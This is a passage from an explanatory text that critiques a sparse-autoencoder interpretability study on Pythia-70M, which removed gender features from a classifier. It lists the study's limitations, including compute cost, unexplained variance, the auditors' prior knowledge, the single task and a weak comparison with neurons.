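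The demonstration also used a small model, Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The method needs sparse autoencoders for many parts of the model, and training these for a larger model takes a lot of compute. The autoencoders failed to capture 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect what they miss. Marks and colleagues also knew that gender was the problem when they judged the features, whereas an auditor of a real system might not know what to look for. Finally, the classifier was used for only one task. In a general-purpose model, deleting the same features could damage tasks that legitimately depend on gender, such as choosing the right pronoun.

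Their comparison with neurons is less conclusive than it looks. They stopped judging neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable, and used the balanced labels to choose the 55 in the table. But they counted every axis of an activation as a neuron, including the axes of the residual stream. The 2026 studies that found neurons easy to name covered only neurons inside the perceptrons.
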